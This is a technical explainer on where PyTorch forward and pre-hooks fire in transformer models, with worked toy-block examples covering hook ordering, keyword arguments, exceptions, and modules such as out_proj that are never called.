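# Where PyTorch forward hooks fire inside transformer models

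## Modules, hooks and the residual stream

PyTorch is an open-source Python library for building, training and running neural networks. Researchers who study openly available language models mostly use it, often through *transformers*, a Hugging Face library that contains the code for model families such as Llama, GPT-2 and Qwen. A PyTorch hook is a function that a user attaches to one part of a network, and PyTorch runs it whenever that part runs. Hooks give access to the numbers inside a model without changing its code, which makes them a basic tool of interpretability research, the study of what networks compute internally. A hook may not capture the numbers the researcher wanted, depending on where it is attached and how the model's code is written.

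### Modules and their names

Such hooks attach to modules, which are instances of PyTorch's class `nn.Module`. A module holds parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its `forward` method does the computation. PyTorch's introduction to the subject, *Modules* (2026), starts with a linear layer whose parameters are a weight matrix and a bias vector. The layer's one-line `forward` method multiplies the input by the weight and adds the bias. For a module `m` and an input `x`, the module call `m(x)` runs the `forward` method and any hooks on the module, whereas `m.forward(x)` runs the method alone.

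Modules can contain other modules. According to PyTorch's *Module*, the reference page for the class, a programmer only has to assign one module to an attribute of another, and PyTorch registers it as a child. The result is a tree, and every module in it has a name, which is the path of attributes leading to it, with dots in between. In one of PyTorch's examples a network `BigNet` has two children, `l1` and `net`, and `net` has two children of its own. The method `named_modules()` lists the whole network under an empty name and then `l1`, `net`, `net.l0` and `net.l1`. Models with many identical layers keep them in a `ModuleList`, a list that registers its members, and there the path contains a number. (An ordinary Python list would not register them, and `named_modules()` would leave them out.)

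The name `model.layers.5.mlp` is a path through nested modules. Tsinghua University's *3 Llama*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the relevant code from the transformers library. The outermost module has an attribute `model`, which holds everything except the last step from vectors to word scores. Inside `model` is a `ModuleList` named `layers`, and each layer has a child named `mlp`, a small feed-forward network (multilayer perceptron). Counting starts at zero, so `layers.5.mlp` is the MLP of the sixth layer. If the inner `LlamaModel` is loaded by itself, the full path to the same module is `layers.5.mlp`.

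Not every step of a computation is a module. In one small network in PyTorch's introduction, the ReLU step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is the module `nn.ReLU()`. In the next network, the same step is a plain function call, `F.relu(x)`, inside the `forward` method. The arithmetic is identical, but a hook can be attached to the step only when it is a module.

### What a hook does

A network's forward pass turns inputs into outputs, and its backward pass computes gradients, which measure how much a final score would change if some earlier value changed slightly. A forward pre-hook runs just before a module's `forward` method and can replace the inputs, and a forward hook runs just after it and can replace the output. A full backward hook runs in the backward pass and receives the gradients at the module's inputs and outputs. Researchers can use these hooks to read or overwrite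 activations (the values a network computes for a particular input) and to read gradients, even in a model that somebody else wrote.

A short working forward hook looks like this:

```python
import torch
from torch import nn

layer = nn.Linear(3, 2)
saved = []

def save_output(module, inputs, output):
    saved.append(output.detach().clone())

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(save_output)
layer(torch.ones(1, 3))
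handle.remove()

print(saved[0].shape)   # torch.Size([1, 2])
```

PyTorch passes the hook three arguments: the module, a tuple of the module's positional inputs, and the output of its `forward` method. Here, the hook `save_output` stores a copy of the output in a list. `detach()` separates the copy from the record that PyTorch keeps for computing gradients, and `clone()` gives it its own memory. Registering the hook returns a handle, whose `remove` method removes the hook. Since `save_output` has no `return` statement, it leaves the layer's output unchanged. If it returned a tensor, PyTorch would use that tensor in place of the layer's output.

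A PyTorch example demonstrates the other uses on a linear layer with three inputs and three outputs. A pre-hook that adds 1 to the input changes the printed result, and so does a forward hook that adds the input to the output. Removing both hooks restores the original output. A full backward hook then replaces every gradient at the layer's input with 42, where each row had previously been 0.4497, −0.5046 and 0.3146. This shows that a backward hook can change gradients as well as read them.

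*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, registers forward hooks on whole layers and on the attention module inside each layer. The hooks clone and detach the tensors they capture, except in one test that needs gradients. In that test, the hook leaves the tensor attached and calls `retain_grad()` on it so that PyTorch keeps its gradient after the backward pass.

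### A transformer block, line by line

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The embeddings go through a stack of blocks (12 in GPT-2 small, 96 in GPT-3), and a last step turns the result into scores for the next token. Code in transformers uses the term decoder layer for a block. Each block has two branches. The attention branch moves information between token positions, and the MLP branch works on every position separately. In the common pre-norm design a block does the following:

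```text
residual = x            # save the input
x = norm1(x)            # normalise
x = attention(x)        # run the attention branch
x = residual + x        # add the result to the saved input

residual = x            # save again
x = norm2(x)            # normalise
x = mlp(x)              # run the MLP branch
x = residual + x        # add
return x
```

Normalising rescales each token's numbers to a standard size. The formula varies by model. *Beyond Importance* (2026), which studies both models, gives the same block for each, except that GPT-2 small uses LayerNorm and Qwen2.5-1.5B uses RMSNorm. Attention works on the rescaled numbers, but the block adds attention's result to the saved input, which has not gone through `norm1`. The MLP half repeats the pattern. "Pre-norm" means that normalisation happens at the start of each branch and not on the path that carries the saved copy.

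During one call, the variable `residual` holds the block's input until the second save, and after that it holds the input plus the attention result. This second value is the mid-block stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) writes it as Z′. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), which looks for representations of emotion, writes it as x̃ and takes measurements both there and at the end of the block.

### The residual stream

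The quantity that each addition updates is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. In their vocabulary a layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it by addition, while the stream itself does no processing. Whatever a layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) puts the same idea in a formula, where *h*(0) is the initial state and *h*(ℓ) is the stream after block ℓ:

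*h*(ℓ) = *h*(0) + the sum of all updates from blocks 1 to ℓ

The additive form lets us edit one contribution at a time. As *Beyond Importance* points out, replacing the vector that one branch writes changes only that branch's term, and the rest of the stream carries through. Later branches then read a different stream, so their contributions may well change too. By the same formula, a pre-norm model with L blocks has 2L + 1 states, the embedding and one after each addition. GPT-2 small has 25, and 12 of those are mid-block.

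In code, the stream is a tensor, PyTorch's multi-dimensional array. Its shape is (batch, sequence, width), meaning the number of prompts, the number of tokens in each prompt, and the number of values per token. Modular's *Transformer block*, part of a guide to building GPT-2, gives the width as 768. Three prompts of ten tokens each therefore make a tensor of shape (3, 10, 768), and `x[:, -1, :]` selects the last position in each prompt. According to comments in PyTorch's code for a pre-norm layer, the attention output has the same shape as the input, which it must because the block adds the two. A tensor of the expected shape may therefore be the stream, a normalised copy of it, or the output of a single branch, so a hook on the wrong module raises no error and returns a tensor that looks right.

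### A block small enough to check by hand

Nobody will notice such a mistake by looking at 768 numbers per token, so the example block from here on has a residual stream of one number per token. Both norms return their input unchanged, attention multiplies its input by 0.5, and the MLP multiplies its input by 2.

```python
class Scale(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, factor):
        super().__init__()
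        self.factor = factor

    def forward(self, x):
        return self.factor * x

class Block(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.norm1 = nn.Identity()
        self.attn = Scale(0.5)
        self.norm2 = nn.Identity()
        self.mlp = Scale(2.0)

    def forward(self, x):
        mid = x + self.attn(self.norm1(x))
        return mid + self.mlp(self.norm2(mid))

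block = Block()
print(block(torch.tensor([[[4.0]]])))   # tensor([[[18.]]])
```

The `forward` method condenses the pseudocode to two lines, one per branch, and `mid` replaces the second `residual`. For input 4, attention returns 2, so the mid-block stream is 4 + 2 = 6. The MLP returns 12, and the block returns 6 + 12 = 18.

The table lists every value that enters or leaves a module during this call. It also names each module's counterparts in two real models, Llama and GPT-2. The Llama names appear in the code of vLLM, an engine for running language models, and the GPT-2 names are those Modular adopts from Hugging Face.

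| Example module | In a Llama layer | In a GPT-2 block | Value in | Value out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `norm1` | `input_layernorm` | `ln_1` | 4 | 4 |
| `attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` | 4 | 2 |
| `norm2` | `post_attention_layernorm` | `ln_2` | 6 | 6 |
| `mlp` | `mlp` | `mlp` | 6 | 12 |
| whole block | whole layer | whole block | 4 | 18 |

A hook receives the values that enter or leave a module call, not the variables inside a `forward` method. A hook on the block receives the input 4 and the output 18, and a hook on `attn` receives 4 and 2. The mid-block stream, 6, is a local variable, `mid`, produced by a plain `+`, which has no module to hook. A hook can read it only because the block passes `mid` to `norm2` as input. The table also shows 6 as the output of `norm2` and the input of `mlp`, but only because the norms in this example are identity functions. In a real model, `norm2` rescales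 its input, so neither of those values is the mid-block stream.

Some mathematically well-defined quantities are never the input or output of a module. For example, Elhage and colleagues show that an attention layer's output equals a sum of separate contributions, one from each of its parallel heads. Efficient code instead concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them once by a single output matrix, so no module returns the contribution of any single head. A hook on the attention module gets only the total, and the researcher has to work out the individual terms from the weights.

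The values at these module boundaries depend on the architecture. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) describes the main variants. GPT-J feeds one normalised input to attention and MLP in parallel, so the example's numbers would give 4 + 2 + 8 = 14, and there would be no mid-block stream. BERT and RoBERTa are post-norm models, which normalise after each addition. A post-norm version of the example block would still return 18 because its norms are identities, but a hook on a real post-norm block gets a normalised sum. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* describes the output of its layers as a state that has already passed through LayerNorm. The same hook on a pre-norm block would return the sum without normalisation.

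The architecture alone does not determine what a hook on a block receives. Llama is a pre-norm model, but the `forward` method of its layer in vLLM takes `hidden_states` and `residual` as separate arguments and returns two tensors. If the example block were written this way, it could return the pair 12 and 6 and leave the last addition to the next layer. A hook on the block would then receive 12 and 6 instead of their sum, 18.

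## What happens during one module call

Python turns `block(x)` into `block.__call__(x)`, and `nn.Module` supplies a `__call__` that runs the hooks around `forward`. According to a 2021 post on PyTorch's developer forum, module hooks depend on `__call__`. The order of events inside `__call__` determines which value a hook receives and whether one hook's change reaches the next.

### The sequence

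Most of the work happens in a method named `_call_impl`. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.module* is an older official copy of the file that defines it. DeepTab's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.module* is a newer copy of the same file, which DeepTab, a library for tabular data, publishes with its documentation. Both copies run the same steps, shortened here:

```text
if there are no hooks on this module and no global hooks:
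    return forward(*args, **kwargs)

for each global pre-hook, then each of this module's pre-hooks:
    run it; if it returns something, that replaces the inputs

if there are backward hooks: prepare the inputs for them
output = forward(*args, **kwargs)

for each global forward hook, then each of this module's forward hooks:
    run it; if it returns something, that replaces the output

if there are backward hooks: prepare the output for them
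return output
```

`args` is the tuple of positional arguments, and `kwargs` is the dictionary of keyword arguments, which the caller passes by name, as in `attn(hidden_states=x)`. A global hook applies to all modules.

PyTorch takes the shortcut at the top only if eight collections are empty: the module's own forward pre-hooks, forward hooks, backward pre-hooks and backward hooks, and the four global equivalents. It checks this separately for each module. If the example block has no hooks, it takes the shortcut, but its `forward` method still calls `attn` as a module, so a hook on `attn` runs as usual. A single global hook turns the shortcut off for every module in the program.

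The two "prepare" steps pass the tensors through an operation that doesn't change their values but lets PyTorch collect their gradients later. The forum post wrongly puts the output's preparation before the forward hooks. In both versions of the source, it comes after them.

The difference can change the gradient that a full backward hook receives. Suppose a forward hook on the example block's `mlp` doubles its output from 12 to 24. The block adds the 24 to the stream, so the gradient of the block's final output with respect to that value is 1. The gradient with respect to the original 12 is 2, because the forward hook doubles any change there. In the actual order, a full backward hook on `mlp` receives 1, but it would receive 2 if the post were right.

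PyTorch builds the list of forward hooks only after `forward` returns, so a pre-hook can register a forward hook on its own module and have it run in the same call. If a forward hook registers another forward hook on the same module, the new one first runs at the next call.

### What a hook receives and what it can return

The arguments depend on how the user registered the hook.

| Registration | PyTorch calls | To replace a value, return |
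|---|---|---|
| `register_forward_pre_hook(hook)` | `hook(module, args)` | a tuple of new positional arguments, or one new value |
| the same, `with_kwargs=True` | `hook(module, args, kwargs)` | the pair `(new_args, new_kwargs)` |
| `register_forward_hook(hook)` | `hook(module, args, output)` | the new output |
| the same, `with_kwargs=True` | `hook(module, args, kwargs, output)` | the new output |

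With `with_kwargs=True`, a forward hook gets `kwargs` before `output`. If someone writes the parameters as `(module, args, output, kwargs)`, Python raises no error when it calls the hook, but `output` holds the dictionary of keyword arguments.

In every row, returning `None` keeps the current value, and anything else counts as a replacement, including 0 and `False`. This catches people who write hooks as one-line lambdas, because a lambda returns whatever its expression evaluates to. Take this hook, where `saved` is a dictionary:

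```python
lambda module, args, output: saved.setdefault("mlp", output.mean())
```

The hook replaces the MLP's whole output with the mean, although it looks as if it only records it. This happens because `setdefault` returns the value it stored, and PyTorch uses that returned value as the output. In a real model, the block then adds this one number to every entry of the residual stream. This raises no error because PyTorch broadcasts a single number to fit any tensor it is added to.

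A plain pre-hook may return a single value, which PyTorch wraps in a tuple unless it is already one. This is convenient for a module with one input, but it can drop an argument when there are two positional inputs. Suppose a block calls `attn(x, mask)` and a pre-hook returns `args[0] + 1`. PyTorch wraps this as `(args[0] + 1,)`, which replaces both arguments. If `forward` has `mask=None` as a default, attention runs without its mask and without raising an error. The hook should return `(args[0] + 1, *args[1:])`, which changes the first argument and passes on the rest.

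When a module's only input is a tuple, such as `(a, b)`, a pre-hook that returns the input has to return `((a, b),)`. If it returns `(a, b)`, PyTorch treats `a` and `b` as two separate arguments.

PyTorch never wraps a forward hook's return value, so the hook has to return the type the calling code expects, which for some transformer modules is a tuple.

A forward hook's `args` are the inputs that `forward` received, including any changes made by pre-hooks. If a pre-hook on the example block adds 1 to the input 4, `args[0]` is 5 in a forward hook on the block, and the output is 22.5 instead of 18. To record the original 4, a researcher needs a pre-hook that runs before the one that adds 1. According to comments in the source, changing `args` from a forward hook has no effect on the module's own computation, because `forward` has already run.

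### Several hooks on one module

Hooks of one kind on one module run in the order of registration, each receiving what the previous one left. Registering a hook with `prepend=True` puts it at the front of the module's list instead. The following code attaches three forward hooks to the example block's `mlp`, which returns 12 for the block input 4:

```python
def make_hook(name, edit):
    def hook(module, args, output):
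        new = edit(output)
        print(name, output.item(), "->", new.item())
        return new
    return hook

a = block.mlp.register_forward_hook(make_hook("A", lambda v: v + 1))
b = block.mlp.register_forward_hook(make_hook("B", lambda v: v * 2))
c = block.mlp.register_forward_hook(make_hook("C", lambda v: v - 2),
                                    prepend=True)

print(block(torch.tensor([[[4.0]]])))
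# C 12.0 -> 10.0
# A 10.0 -> 11.0
# B 11.0 -> 22.0
# tensor([[[28.]]])

for handle in (a, b, c):
    handle.remove()
```

Hook C runs first, although it was registered last, because it uses `prepend=True`. Only C receives the MLP's original output, 12. The block adds the output of the last hook, 22, to the mid-block stream, 6, and returns 28. Without `prepend=True`, the hooks would change the MLP's output from 12 to 13, then 26, then 24, and the block would return 30.

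A hook that saves activations may record an edited value if another hook runs before it. Registering the saving hook with `prepend=True` saves the module's own output, while registering it last saves what the rest of the model receives.

If several hooks use `prepend=True`, the most recently registered one goes to the front. PyTorch's test suite checks this with five forward hooks, numbered 0 to 4 in order of registration, where hooks 1 and 4 use the option. They run in the order 4, 1, 0, 2, 3.

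Global hooks run before a module's own hooks, even those registered with `prepend=True`. The functions that register them, `register_module_forward_pre_hook` and `register_module_forward_hook`, are in the file `torch.nn.modules.module` and don't belong to any one module. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* warns that global hooks add global state and are only for debugging and profiling. A global forward hook that returns a value would replace the output of every module in every model the program runs. Global hooks are still very useful for printing what happens during a call.

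### Parents and children

A parent module calls its children from inside its own `forward` method. Each child's call therefore runs from start to finish, hooks included, before the parent's forward hooks get their turn. Two global hooks make this visible on the example block:

```python
from torch.nn.modules.module import (
    register_module_forward_pre_hook,
    register_module_forward_hook,
)

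names = {m: name or "block" for name, m in block.named_modules()}

before = register_module_forward_pre_hook(
    lambda m, args: print("start ", names[m], args[0].item()))
after = register_module_forward_hook(
    lambda m, args, out: print("finish", names[m], out.item()))

block(torch.tensor([[[4.0]]]))
before.remove()
after.remove()
```

(These lambdas are safe because `print` returns `None`.) The output is:

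```text
start  block 4.0
start  norm1 4.0
finish norm1 4.0
start  attn 4.0
finish attn 2.0
start  norm2 6.0
finish norm2 6.0
start  mlp 6.0
finish mlp 12.0
finish block 18.0
```

A pre-hook on the block can thus change the inputs of all four children. A forward hook on the block runs after the children have finished, so in that call it can change only the output passed to the next block. A change made at a child does reach the block's forward hook, so with hooks A, B and C in place, that hook would have received 28.

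The order also lets a parent's forward hook use what its children's hooks stored, because the entries for `attn` and `mlp` from the same call already exist when it runs. In a parent's pre-hook, those entries would be missing on the first call and would hold the previous call's values on later ones, which could easily go unnoticed.

### When an exception interrupts the call

If `forward` raises an exception, an ordinary forward hook does not run. This is a problem for pairs of hooks in which the pre-hook starts something and the forward hook ends it, such as a timer or a temporary setting. Registering the forward hook with `always_call=True` makes PyTorch run it anyway. On the example block, a string in place of a number is enough to cause an error:

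```python
def report(module, args, output):
    print("output:", output)

handle = block.attn.register_forward_hook(report, always_call=True)

try:
    block("four")            # 0.5 * "four" raises a TypeError
except TypeError:
    print("the error still reaches the caller")

handle.remove()
# output: None
# the error still reaches the caller
```

If `forward` raises an exception, a hook registered with `always_call=True` receives `None` because there is no output yet. If another forward hook raised the exception, the `always_call` hook receives the output as it was at that point. PyTorch re-raises the original exception whatever the hook returns, so `always_call` is useful for cleanup but can't stop the call from failing. A hook written for normal use may well fail on `None`, for example by trying to read its shape. PyTorch then turns the hook's error into a warning and still raises the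 original exception.

Android's copy of the tests covers several such cases. A pre-hook appends 2 to a list, and a forward hook with `always_call=True` appends −1. After a `forward` that fails on purpose, the list is [2, −1], which shows that the forward hook still ran. A successful call appends one more pair, so the hook does not run twice. The forward hook also runs when the pre-hook raises an exception after appending its 2, even though `forward` never starts.

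The `always_call` option does not work as its name suggests in two cases. First, PyTorch skips this handling while its compiler, `torch.compile`, is processing a model. According to a comment in the source, it should not be tried there. The second case is an apparent bug in the newer source from DeepTab. If a global forward hook has both `always_call=True` and `with_kwargs=True`, PyTorch calls it with three arguments instead of four after an exception. A hook that expects all four fails with a `TypeError`, which PyTorch reduces to a warning, and the cleanup never happens. Hooks on individual modules get the right arguments.

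### Inputs passed by keyword

A plain pre-hook receives only positional arguments. PyTorch passes keyword arguments directly to `forward`. Many transformer blocks call their attention module with keyword arguments, and that module is one of the most common places to put a hook. In the 4.x releases of transformers, a Llama layer passes every argument to `self_attn` by keyword, including `hidden_states` and the mask, but passes the input to `mlp` by position. A pre-hook that works on `mlp` can therefore fail on `self_attn`.

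A small variant of the example block reproduces the problem:

```python
class KeywordAttention(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, hidden_states):
        return 0.5 * hidden_states

class KeywordBlock(Block):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.attn = KeywordAttention()

    def forward(self, x):
        mid = x + self.attn(hidden_states=self.norm1(x))
        return mid + self.mlp(self.norm2(mid))

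kw_block = KeywordBlock()

def plain_hook(module, args):
    print(args)

handle = kw_block.attn.register_forward_pre_hook(plain_hook)
kw_block(torch.tensor([[[4.0]]]))   # prints ()
handle.remove()
```

The hook fires, and its `args` is an empty tuple. If the hook reads `args[0]`, Python raises an `IndexError`, which at least points to the problem. If it ignores `args` and returns a replacement tensor, `forward` gets that tensor by position and the original by name, and Python raises an error about multiple values for `hidden_states`. The worst case is a hook that loops over `args` and saves each tensor it finds. It saves nothing and raises no error, so it looks as if it never ran.

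A plain forward hook on the same module also gets an empty `args`. Its `output` is unaffected, so people notice the missing input only when they want to compare it with the output.

The remedy is `with_kwargs=True`, which PyTorch added to both kinds of hook in the change PyTorch's *Allow Module forward-pre and forward hooks to take kwargs* and first released in version 2.0. The following hook adds 2 to the hidden states whichever way the block passes them:

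```python
def add_two(module, args, kwargs):
    if "hidden_states" in kwargs:
        new = kwargs["hidden_states"] + 2
        return args, {**kwargs, "hidden_states": new}
    return (args[0] + 2, *args[1:]), kwargs

handle = kw_block.attn.register_forward_pre_hook(add_two, with_kwargs=True)
print(kw_block(torch.tensor([[[4.0]]])))   # tensor([[[21.]]])
handle.remove()
```

Attention now gets 6 instead of 4 and returns 3. The saved input is still 4, so the mid-block stream is 7, the MLP returns 14, and the block returns 21. (Adding 2 to the block's own input would have given 27.)

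The return rules are stricter here than for a plain pre-hook. PyTorch raises a `RuntimeError` unless the hook returns `None` or a tuple of exactly two items. It also doesn't wrap a single value inside that pair in a tuple, so `return args[0] + 2, kwargs` is a mistake on a module that takes its input by position. Python would unpack the tensor along its first dimension, the batch. With three prompts, `forward` receives three arguments and fails if it accepts only one. With one prompt, it receives a single tensor that has lost its batch dimension, and in the original example block the addition broadcasts the result back to the expected shape, which hides the error.

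PyTorch calls `forward` using the same `kwargs` dictionary that it gives the hook, so a hook that changes an entry changes the call even if it returns `None`. A hook that only inspects the arguments should read `kwargs["hidden_states"]` rather than use `kwargs.pop("hidden_states")`, which would remove the argument before attention receives it.

A forward hook with `with_kwargs=True` receives the keyword arguments as the pre-hooks left them. In a test in the Android copy, a module adds a keyword argument `bias` to its input `x`. A pre-hook doubles `bias`, and a forward hook adds `bias` to the output again. The result is `x` plus four times the original `bias`, because both additions use the doubled value.

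Global pre-hooks do not have the `with_kwargs` option, so on a Llama model a global pre-hook gets an empty tuple at every attention module, and the `args[0]` in the printing example above would raise an `IndexError`. Global forward hooks lacked the option in the older official source but have it in the newer copy. PyTorch's reference page for version 2.13 lists `with_kwargs` among the registration function's arguments but still says that hooks do not receive keyword arguments. The newer source does pass them when the option is on.

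A quick way to see how a module in an unfamiliar model receives its inputs is to register a pre-hook on it with `with_kwargs=True`, have the hook print `len(args)` and `list(kwargs)`, and run one short prompt. The result applies to the installed version of the library, and a later release may pass the inputs differently.

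## Why a registered hook may never fire

Registering a hook adds a function to a dictionary on the module. PyTorch runs the hook only when the module is called, and it doesn't check whether that will ever happen, so a hook on an uncalled module never fires and produces no error or warning. If the hook was meant to save activations, the empty list reveals the problem. The failure is more dangerous when the hook was meant to edit activations. If a researcher tries to zero a component's output to test whether the model needs it, but the hook never runs, the model's answers stay the same, which looks like evidence that the component is unimportant.

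### Counting calls in one pass

The quickest check is to put a counting hook on every named module, run the model once, and list the modules whose count is still zero:

```python
def uncalled(model, run):
    counts, handles = {}, []
    for name, module in model.named_modules():
        counts[name] = 0

        def count(module, args, name=name):
            counts[name] += 1

        handles.append(module.register_forward_pre_hook(count))
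    try:
        with torch.no_grad():
            run()
    finally:
        for handle in handles:
            handle.remove()
    return [name for name, n in counts.items() if n == 0]
```

The argument `name=name` gives each hook its own name. Without it, every hook would add to the count of the last module in the loop. The function `run` should call the model the same way the real experiment does, because some of the causes below depend on how the model is called.

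Here is the check on a model made of two example blocks:

```python
class TinyModel(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, *blocks):
        super().__init__()
        self.layers = nn.ModuleList(blocks)

    def forward(self, x):
        for layer in self.layers:
            x = layer(x)
        return x

x = torch.tensor([[[4.0]]])
model = TinyModel(Block(), Block())
print(model(x))                            # tensor([[[81.]]])
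print(uncalled(model, lambda: model(x)))   # ['layers']
```

The model has twelve modules, and eleven of them run. The exception is `layers`.

For models in the transformers library, Hugging Face's *Model debugging toolboxes* describes a context manager, `model_addition_debugger_context`, that tracks all the forward calls in one pass and writes a slice of each input and output to a nested JSON file. Hugging Face intends it for people adding new models to the library, but researchers can also use the file to see which modules ran.

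### Containers that nobody calls

`layers` is a `ModuleList`. The model's `forward` method loops over the list's members and calls each one, but it never calls the list itself, which has no `forward` method and would raise an error if called. PyTorch still accepts a hook on the list because a `ModuleList` is an `nn.Module`, but the hook never fires. The same is true of `ModuleDict`.

The remedy is to register the hook on the members:

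```python
handles = [layer.register_forward_hook(save_output) for layer in model.layers]
```

If only the final result of the stack matters, a hook on `model.layers[-1]` is enough. Unlike `nn.ModuleList`, `nn.Sequential` has a `forward` method, which runs its members in order. A hook on a `Sequential` fires when the parent calls the `Sequential` as a whole, but not when the parent loops over its members.

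PyTorch's `TransformerEncoder` takes one layer and the number of layers to create. PyTorch's source code shows that the encoder makes that many deep copies of the layer, stores them in a `ModuleList` and runs only the copies. If a user registers a hook on the original layer after creating the encoder, the hook will never fire unless other code calls that layer. The user has to register it on `encoder.layers[0]` or another copy instead.

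### Direct calls to `forward` and other methods

A direct call to `forward` bypasses `__call__` and, in the words of PyTorch's standard warning, which DeepTrackAI repeats in the documentation of its own deep-learning library, "silently ignores" the registered hooks. The counting function shows how far the effect reaches:

```python
print(uncalled(model, lambda: model.forward(x)))   # ['', 'layers']
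```

The empty name belongs to the outermost model, whose hooks no longer run. Hooks inside it still fire, because the model's `forward` method calls the blocks as modules. Since most hooks work, the researcher may look for the fault in the one that doesn't.

Published example code often calls `forward` directly. The examples for Hugging Face's debugging tool run the model with `model.forward(**inputs)`, and anyone who copies that line into an experiment bypasses the hooks on the outermost model. Hooks on an encoder also do not fire if its parent runs `self.encoder.encode(x)` and `encode` does the computation itself without calling the encoder as a module. The `generate` method in transformers does trigger the model's hooks, because it calls the model as a module for each step.

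If the researcher's own code calls `model.forward(x)`, changing the call to `model(x)` lets the hook fire. If the direct call is inside a library, a hook on a nearby module can often capture the same value. For example, if a parent runs `self.mlp.forward(x)` and the MLP ends with a linear layer that it calls normally, a forward hook on that linear layer receives the MLP's output. As a last resort, a researcher can assign a wrapper function to `block.mlp.forward`, which both direct calls and module calls will then use. Running `del block.mlp.forward` restores the original method.

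### Weights that the parent uses without calling the child

A parent can also read a child's weights and do the child's arithmetic itself. This version of the example block does so with the MLP:

```python
class FunctionalBlock(Block):
    def forward(self, x):
        mid = x + self.attn(self.norm1(x))
        return mid + self.mlp.factor * self.norm2(mid)

model = TinyModel(Block(), FunctionalBlock())
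print(model(x))                            # tensor([[[81.]]])
print(uncalled(model, lambda: model(x)))   # ['layers', 'layers.1.mlp']
```

The hooks on `mlp` don't run because the code never calls `mlp`. The result is still 81, the MLP still appears in `named_modules()`, and changing `mlp.factor` would still change the result.

A hook that fires at least once can still miss some uses of a module's weights. Some language models use one matrix both to look up the embeddings at the start and to compute the word scores at the end. If such a model calls its embedding module for the lookup but reads `embedding.weight` directly for the scores, a hook on the module fires only for the lookup.

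#### The `out_proj` case

The best-known example is `nn.MultiheadAttention`, PyTorch's built-in attention module. It has a child module for its last step, multiplication by the output matrix: a linear layer called `out_proj`. In the forum thread *Pytorch Transformer doesn't work with register_forward_pre_hook*, a user put the same pre-hook on `out_proj` and on an ordinary linear layer at the end of the model. Only the hook on the ordinary layer fired, printing one line. The first person to reply took that line to mean everything worked, until the user explained that there should have been two.

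The reply then explained that a forward hook on `out_proj` doesn't fire because `nn.MultiheadAttention` never calls that module. This is still visible in the copy of PyTorch's source included in the documentation of OneDL MMDetection, an image-detection library. The `forward` method of `nn.MultiheadAttention` can take one of three routes. One runs a fused native routine, and the other two call `F.multi_head_attention_forward` with slightly different arguments. All three use `self.out_proj` only to store its weight and bias, which they pass on as plain tensors instead of calling `self.out_proj(...)`.

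A user can easily expect a hook on `out_proj` to fire, because the module appears when the model is printed, its weights are in the saved checkpoint, and training updates them. The query, key and value projections are less confusing because, in the usual configuration, they have no module to hook. Their weights are stored together in a single parameter, `in_proj_weight`, whose number of rows is three times the embedding dimension.

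What to do instead depends on which value the researcher wanted:

- **The output of `out_proj`** is also the output of the whole attention module, since the multiplication is the last step. A forward hook on `self_attn` receives it as the first item of a tuple.
- **The input of `out_proj`**, the concatenated head results, exists only inside the routine. One solution is to replace the module with a version that uses separate linear layers and to copy the weights over. PyTorch did something similar to make attention work with quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.ao.nn.quantizable.modules.activation*, that version "reimplements it by explicitly instantiating the linear layers".

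The head results can also be computed from the attention weights, which tell how strongly each position attends to each other one. `nn.MultiheadAttention` returns these by default, but PyTorch's encoder layer turns them off with `need_weights=False`. A pre-hook can change that:

```python
def return_weights(module, args, kwargs):
    return args, {**kwargs, "need_weights": True,
                  "average_attn_weights": False}

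handle = encoder_layer.self_attn.register_forward_pre_hook(
    return_weights, with_kwargs=True)
```

A forward hook on `self_attn` then receives a tensor of shape (batch, heads, queries, keys) in `output[1]`. The encoder layer uses only `output[0]`, so the extra item doesn't affect it. To get one head's result, the researcher multiplies its attention weights by its values, which are computed from the attention input, the last third of `in_proj_weight` and the matching part of the bias.

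Many models in transformers don't have this problem. The Llama code calls its output projection, `o_proj`, as a module, so a pre-hook there receives the concatenated heads.

In another thread, *Activation functions in nn.TransformerEncoderLayer*, a user wanted to count ReLU units that never become active but couldn't find the ReLU in the printed list of modules. By default, the encoder layer calls the function `F.relu`, so there is no ReLU module to hook. The layer passes the ReLU's result directly to its child module `dropout`, where a pre-hook can read it. Alternatively, building the layer with `activation=nn.ReLU()` provides a module to hook.

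### The fused path in PyTorch's encoder layer

`nn.TransformerEncoderLayer`, PyTorch's built-in encoder block, can skip all of its submodules. Under certain conditions, its `forward` method passes every weight to a single fused routine, `torch._transformer_encoder_layer_fwd`, and returns the result. PyTorch's *TransformerEncoderLayer*, the reference page for version 2.11, lists the conditions. The main ones are that the model is in evaluation mode, that PyTorch isn't recording gradients, that the input is a batch with `batch_first=True`, and that the activation is ReLU or GELU. These are the usual settings for studying a trained model, so a hook on a submodule could fire throughout training and stop firing after `model.eval()`.

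Current PyTorch avoids the problem by switching the fused path off when there are hooks. Before it chooses a path, the layer looks for forward hooks and forward pre-hooks on itself and on every module inside it. If it finds any, it runs the children one by one. The copy of the file that PyTorch published in September 2024 doesn't contain this check, and the 2.11 reference page doesn't mention hooks among the conditions, so the documentation is no guide to what an installed version does. The counting function is:

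```python
encoder_layer = nn.TransformerEncoderLayer(
    d_model=8, nhead=2, batch_first=True).eval()
print(uncalled(encoder_layer,
               lambda: encoder_layer(torch.rand(1, 3, 8))))
# with the check:      ['self_attn.out_proj']
# without the check:   all nine modules inside the layer
```

Even with the check, a hook on `out_proj` doesn't fire. The hook makes the layer leave the fused path, but the ordinary path doesn't call `out_proj` either.

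The thread *`register_forward_hook` doesn't work for NestedTensor* describes a problem with loading a trained model and collecting weights from its last attention layer. A NestedTensor stores sequences of different lengths without padding, and PyTorch's encoder can use it on its fast path. On a version without the check, the fix is to call `torch.backends.mha.set_fastpath_enabled(False)`, which turns off the fast path for the whole program.

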